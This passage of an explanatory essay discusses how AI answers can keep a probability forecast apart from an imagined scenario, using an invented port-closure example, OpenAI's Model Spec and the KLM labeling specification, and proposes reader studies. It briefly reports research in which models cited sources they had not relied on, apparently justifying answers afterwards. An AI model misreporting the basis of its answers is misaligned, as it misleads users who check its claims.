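OpenAI did consider invented figures in another example, where a user asks for fake government statistics for a satirical article. The model supplies an unemployment rate of 2.3 percent and offers more "fictional figures". OpenAI comments that this isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. This user doesn't expect the figures to be true, but a colleague who receives the same paragraph by email has no way to know that anyone asked for fiction.

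OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, after a larger revision on 29 October, honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this revision also dropped most of the style rules. The 2025 wording therefore shows what OpenAI advised then, and its current default may differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

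OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. An answer that mixes a forecast with a story may well be such a situation. Broad values probably help a capable model more than a rule about percentages would, but they make its behaviour harder for outsiders to predict. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave (OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*), and finding out whether they do requires testing them.

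### Three answers to one question

Suppose an importer asks whether a labour dispute will close a nearby port this year, and what a bad year would look like. All the figures in this example are invented.

Disputes closed the port for at least a day in 3 of the past 20 years, so the base rate is 15 percent. The dockworkers' contract expires in June. Contracts expired in 5 of those 20 years, and the port closed in 2 of the 5, or 40 percent. Five years is a small sample, so the assistant raises its estimate only part of the way from 15 to 40 percent, using its judgement to choose 25.

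For the bad year, the assistant imagines a closure of more than two weeks that ends when the government intervenes. At similar ports, 4 out of 10 closures lasted that long, and the government intervened in 2 of those 4. The possible outcomes then look like this.

| What happens this year | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No closure | 1 − 0.25 | 75% |
| A closure of two weeks or less | 0.25 × 0.60 | 15% |
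| A longer closure without government intervention | 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 | 5% |
| A longer closure with government intervention | 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 | 5% |

An assistant that blends everything together might write:

> There is about a 25 percent chance that the port will close this year. Talks break down on 14 June and the crane operators walk out. By the third week 23 ships are waiting offshore, and the government orders both sides back to work.

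The importer could easily apply the 25 percent to the whole story, which would make it seem at least five times too likely. The figure of 23 ships also looks like the result of a calculation. The only clue that it isn't is the switch to the present tense.

The assistant could put a label at the top and leave the rest alone:

> Scenario, not a forecast
>
> There is about a 25 percent chance that the port will close this year. Talks break down on 14 June and the crane operators walk out. By the third week 23 ships are waiting offshore, and the government orders both sides back to work.

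The label fits the story but not the opening sentence, which is a forecast. An importer who trusts the label may ignore the most useful number in the answer, and one who copies the paragraph into an email will probably leave out the label.

Here is a version that separates the two:

> I forecast about a 25 percent chance that a labour dispute will close the port for at least a day this year. Disputes closed it in 3 of the past 20 years, which gives 15 percent. I went higher because the dockworkers' contract expires in June, and the port closed in 2 of the 5 years when a contract expired. The size of that increase is my judgement. The chance of no closure is 75 percent, of a closure of up to two weeks 15 percent, and of a longer one 10 percent. For planning, here is an imagined bad year in which talks break down on 14 June and the crane operators walk out. By the story's third week, 23 ships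 are waiting offshore, and the government orders both sides back to work. I made up the date and the number of ships. The chance of a closure of more than two weeks that ends with government intervention is about 5 percent, which is included in the 25 percent.

The 5 percent applies to the story's outline. A walkout on exactly 14 June that leaves exactly 23 ships waiting is far less likely, so the assistant states which event the probability covers. At the end of the year, readers can score the 25 percent by checking whether the port closed, but they can't score the 23 ships because the assistant never predicted them.

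### Choosing the format

The separated answer gives the estimate first, so a reader who stops early still gets it. The reader also sees the 75 percent chance of no closure before picturing an idle port. But the story comes last and may be what the reader remembers. Experiments offer little guidance on which order is better, though order made little difference to Hirt and Markman's students. Repeating a probability after the story is an easy precaution.

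An assistant can put the story in its own block, mark it within each sentence, or do both. A block is easier to read, and people who don't want the story can skip it. But someone who copies one sentence from the block leaves the heading behind. Marks such as "in this story" stay with the claim, though repeating them in every sentence would be tiresome. It makes sense to use a block and add inline marks only to sentences that could pass for fact, usually those with a number, a date or a real name.

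The number of labels involves a similar trade-off. One label for the whole answer is short, but in the port example it mislabels the forecast. Labeling every claim would be more exact, but the assistant could get more labels wrong, and readers tend to believe wrong labels. Labeling each passage is a reasonable compromise, as long as the assistant labels both the forecast and the story.

Readers need the number more than a word such as "unlikely". A 25 percent chance can be called "unlikely" on the US, UK and IPCC scales, but a reader who sees only the word may think that a closure isn't worth preparing for. The story's 5 percent is even harder to put into words, because it sits on the border between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely" on the US scale. A word can still help someone who finds percentages hard to use, but "about one in four" may help them just as much.

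Stating the basis lets the importer challenge the forecast. If they know that a new contract is already agreed, they can disregard the June deadline and move the estimate back towards 15 percent. But a model may not have used the basis it states. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) cites research in which models hadn't relied on the cited source for up to 57 percent of citations, and had apparently found a justification afterwards. A short basis that someone can check, such as "3 of the past 20 years", is better than a long explanation, which may only make readers more confident.

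The hardest choice is whether to give the scenario a probability. If the answer doesn't include one, readers will supply their own, much as researchers did when they called RCP8.5 "business as usual". But a probability may lead readers to take the story more seriously than it deserves, especially if the number comes from multiplying several guesses. If the 40 and 50 percent in the port example could each be off by 20 points in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 1.5 percent (0.25 × 0.2 × 0.3) to 10.5 percent (0.25 × 0.6 × 0.7).

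The importer can still learn from a range of 1.5 to 10.5 percent that the story is improbable. If the assistant has no comparable cases, it should write "I haven't estimated how likely this is". That is better than saying nothing or writing "this is unlikely", which is itself an estimate.

### Labels by formula

An assistant could also assign labels by a fixed rule. Ozturk and Aydiner's Knowledge Layer Model, or KLM, is an open specification for a record accompanying each AI answer. The record links the answer's claims to evidence and stores scores for factors such as the amount of evidence, whether the sources conflict and how recent they are. It also lists the model's declared confidence separately from the confidence the recorded evidence supports, and notes the gap between them.

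One version of the specification turns these scores into labels. The software goes down the list and uses the first rule that fits.

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Speculative | Evidence below 0.05 |
| Contested | Coherence below 0.40 and evidence at least 0.20 |
| Outdated | Freshness below 0.30 |
| Stable | Grounded confidence at least 0.65, evidence at least 0.60, coherence at least 0.72 and attributed mass at least 0.65 |
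| Probable | Evidence at least 0.35 and declared confidence at least 0.45, or grounded confidence at least 0.55 |
| Uncertain | No earlier rule fits |

These thresholds are an option in the specification, and the live version of SEDIM, the authors' own system, doesn't use them.

Fixed thresholds let anyone see why a claim got its label, but the label can mislead because it describes how well the claim is supported rather than how likely the event is. In the port example, the figure of 23 ships has no evidence behind it, so it would score 0 and correctly be labeled "speculative". Suppose the 25 percent forecast has an evidence score of 0.5 and a declared confidence of 0.6, with recent sources that agree fairly well. It would be labeled "probable", and a reader who sees that word beside "a 25 percent chance of closure" may conclude that the port will probably close.

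Missing scores cause a different problem. Ozturk and Aydiner sensibly require software to record a missing measurement as missing, with a reason, instead of entering a zero. The labeling rules then skip any condition that needs the missing score. If the software can't produce the evidence and grounded-confidence scores for the 23 ships, the "speculative" rule doesn't apply. Unless they count as outdated, the ships are then labeled "uncertain", which sounds like a cautious estimate.

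Even with perfect scores, the rules measure how much evidence a claim has, not what kind of claim it is. A sincere hunch about next year's wages and an invented ship count would both be labeled "speculative". A detail from a well-researched scenario, such as the 800 deaths that USGS calculated for its imaginary earthquake, might be labeled "stable". An assistant would need a separate "imagined" label, which it could apply without scores if it kept track of which passages it wrote as a story.

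#### What went wrong in the tests

Ozturk and Aydiner report several negative results that matter for software meant to find unsupported claims. In one test, they used scores based on matching words to distinguish 12 cases where the source didn't address a claim from 64 where it contradicted the claim. There are 768 possible pairs with one case of each kind, and the scores ranked about 6 of them correctly, or 0.8 percent. Random scores would have ranked about half correctly.

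The scores were therefore almost perfectly backwards. One likely reason is that a contradiction repeats most of the claim's words. "The port closed for 20 days" and "The port never closed for 20 days" match closely, while a page about fishing quotas matches neither. Software that treats matching words as support would rate the contradiction as better support than the irrelevant page.

A separate detector for contradictions caught 52 of 59 in a held-back test set, but it did much worse on live answers. The main version flagged 33 of 59 answers that contained invented material and 46 of 137 clean ones, so more than half of its warnings in that sample were false alarms. A second version flagged fewer clean answers, 34, but caught only 19 answers with invented material. Neither version met the study's own criteria.

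Another failure happened before the model wrote anything. In 118 of 221 selected cases, the system dropped the text containing the right answer while fitting sources into the model's input. After a repair, it kept the text in all 221. An assistant with this fault could list a source that it had found but never read.

The records themselves also had problems. One record from the live system passed one of six checks and failed three, and the software couldn't perform the other two.

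All these experiments were internal, and both authors work for the company that develops SEDIM, so outsiders should be careful with both the successes and the failures. KLM also proposes testing whether labels are consistent, but this hasn't been done yet. For now, KLM offers some good ideas about what to record. Its results give little reason to let software decide afterward which claims are imaginary, since the assistant can better mark a story while writing it.

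### Clutter, over-hedging and ignored labels

The separated port answer is almost four times as long as the blended one. Many users won't want the longer answer, and developers know it. OpenAI's release notes describe a March 2026 update to one of its models that reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback, and a May update to a later model that made overly long or bullet-heavy answers less common.

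But most of the additional length comes from the reasoning and the list of outcomes. An assistant can offer those on request and still keep the two kinds of claim apart:

> The chance is about 25 percent, because disputes closed the port in 3 of the past 20 years and the dockworkers' contract expires in June. One imagined scenario for planning is a closure that lasts over two weeks before the government ends it. That scenario has about a 5 percent chance.

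This answer is about as long as the blended one. It leaves out the 23 ships, which the importer didn't need. If the importer had asked only whether the port would close, the assistant could have left out the story altogether, which is often the best way to avoid clutter.

Some people will worry that more labels mean more hedging. OpenAI's 2025 Spec ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a reader who has to read several warnings before the forecast might well agree. Ozturk and Aydiner similarly want tests to count needless refusals as well as unsupported claims, because a system that refused every hard question would never make an unsupported claim.

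Separating the claims doesn't require much hedging, though. The assistant can say bluntly, "I made up the date and the number of ships" and "Disputes closed it in 3 of the past 20 years." It is unsure whether the port will close, and it has already said so by giving a 25 percent chance. Adding "possibly" or "it is worth noting that predictions are uncertain" would lengthen the answer without telling the importer anything new. For a forecast, the confident right answer in OpenAI's ranking is a well-calibrated probability, stated plainly.

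The objection that readers ignore labels is harder to answer. Experiments with fiction and news suggest that general warnings do little, and a heading above a story may not work any better, so the separated answer doesn't depend on its headings. Someone who skips the heading "Imagined bad year, for planning" still reads "In this story", and the list of outcomes still shows that most of the probability is on no closure.

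A label can also help people who didn't notice it at first. If the importer's boss later asks where the figure of 23 ships came from, the importer can go back to the answer and check. That benefit wouldn't justify the format if it failed with most readers. If people who see the separated answer rate the story as just as likely as people who see the blended answer do, a developer should look for a better format.

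### Testing whether it works

Researchers have measured whether models' hedges match their internal confidence and whether summaries keep the hedges in the original text. Those tests don't measure what people believe after reading a forecast and a story together. The port example is enough to build some tests of this, although a real study would need many questions on different subjects.

#### Asking readers for the probability

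The most direct test is to show each person one of three answers at random (the blended one, the one with a header or the separated one) and ask two questions: "According to this answer, how likely is the port to close this year?" and "How likely is a closure of more than two weeks that ends with government intervention?" The correct responses are 25 and 5 percent.

All three versions should contain the 5 percent. Otherwise, the separated answer could do better just because it includes a number that the others leave out, rather than because of its format. A fourth group should read the forecast without any story. People in every group should also say how likely they think each event is, because someone can report the 5 percent correctly and still be convinced that the government will have to intervene. Comparing the first three groups' beliefs with the fourth group's would show how much the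 story changed what people believed.

Some readers will probably rate the long closure as more likely than a closure of any kind, which it can't be. The share who do so is a useful result whether or not the assistant's 25 percent was a good forecast.

A separate group of readers should answer the questions a week later, because answering on the first day might help the first group remember. A format could do well at first but fail later if people remember the ships and forget the words "in this story". The delayed group should also say whether the 23 ships came from port records, a calculation or a scenario the assistant invented.

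Such a study needn't be large. If people's answers typically vary by about 20 points (one standard deviation), 63 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two formats, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 250 in each group.

#### Changing the story and the evidence

Researchers can also test the model by asking for a forecast and a plain story, then asking for the forecast again with a more vivid story. The new story might include fruit rotting in containers and a crane operator missing a daughter's birthday. These details don't make the talks more or less likely to fail, so the forecast should stay at 25 percent.

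Then they would change the evidence. If disputes had closed the port in 9 of the past 20 years, the base rate would be 45 percent and the forecast should rise well above 25 percent. If the union had already signed a new contract, the forecast should fall, because only one of the port's three closures came in the 15 years when no contract expired, a rate of about 7 percent.

Both tests are needed, because a model that always answers 25 percent would pass the vividness test, and a model that changes its estimate after every new sentence would pass the evidence test.

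| How the model behaves | More vivid story | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast rests on evidence | Stays the same | Changes |
| The model repeats a stock number | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The forecast reacts to any new text | Changes | Changes |

Ozturk and Aydiner ran an experiment of the second kind. They changed a value in a source, and all five answers used the new value. This is encouraging, but five answers is a very small sample, Ozturk and Aydiner didn't complete the rest of their planned procedure, and copying a changed value is easier than working out how it affects a forecast.

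Each version needs many runs, because a model's output varies even when the prompt stays the same. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a test in which one prompt, repeated 1,000 times at a setting meant to remove randomness, produced 80 different texts. If a forecast moves from 25 to 30 percent after a single run with a vivid story, the change could be chance. An average shift of 5 points over 50 runs is much harder to explain that way.

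Researchers can also show the same stories to human readers, with the same 25 and 5 percent printed beside both the plain and the vivid versions. The vivid version may change readers' estimates even when it doesn't change the model's.

#### Looking for the label in a summary

The last test is to have a model shorten each of the three answers, or turn it into an email, and then look for the 23 ships in the result. The new version can leave them out or mention them as part of an imagined closure, but it fails if it presents them as a fact or a forecast.

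Suppose that, out of 100 summaries, 40 leave out the ships, 45 mention them as part of a story and 15 present them as real. The failure rate is 15 of the 60 summaries that mention them, or 25 percent. Dividing by all 100 would make a model look better just for writing shorter summaries. The researchers should also check that each summary keeps the original 25 percent estimate and applies it to a closure of any length, since a summary that applies it to the government's intervention is just as misleading.

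Some of the answers should contain only official figures, to catch the opposite mistake of labeling real figures as imagined. A model that adds "in this scenario" to these answers is applying the label by habit. Another language model can do most of the counting, with people checking a sample of its decisions.
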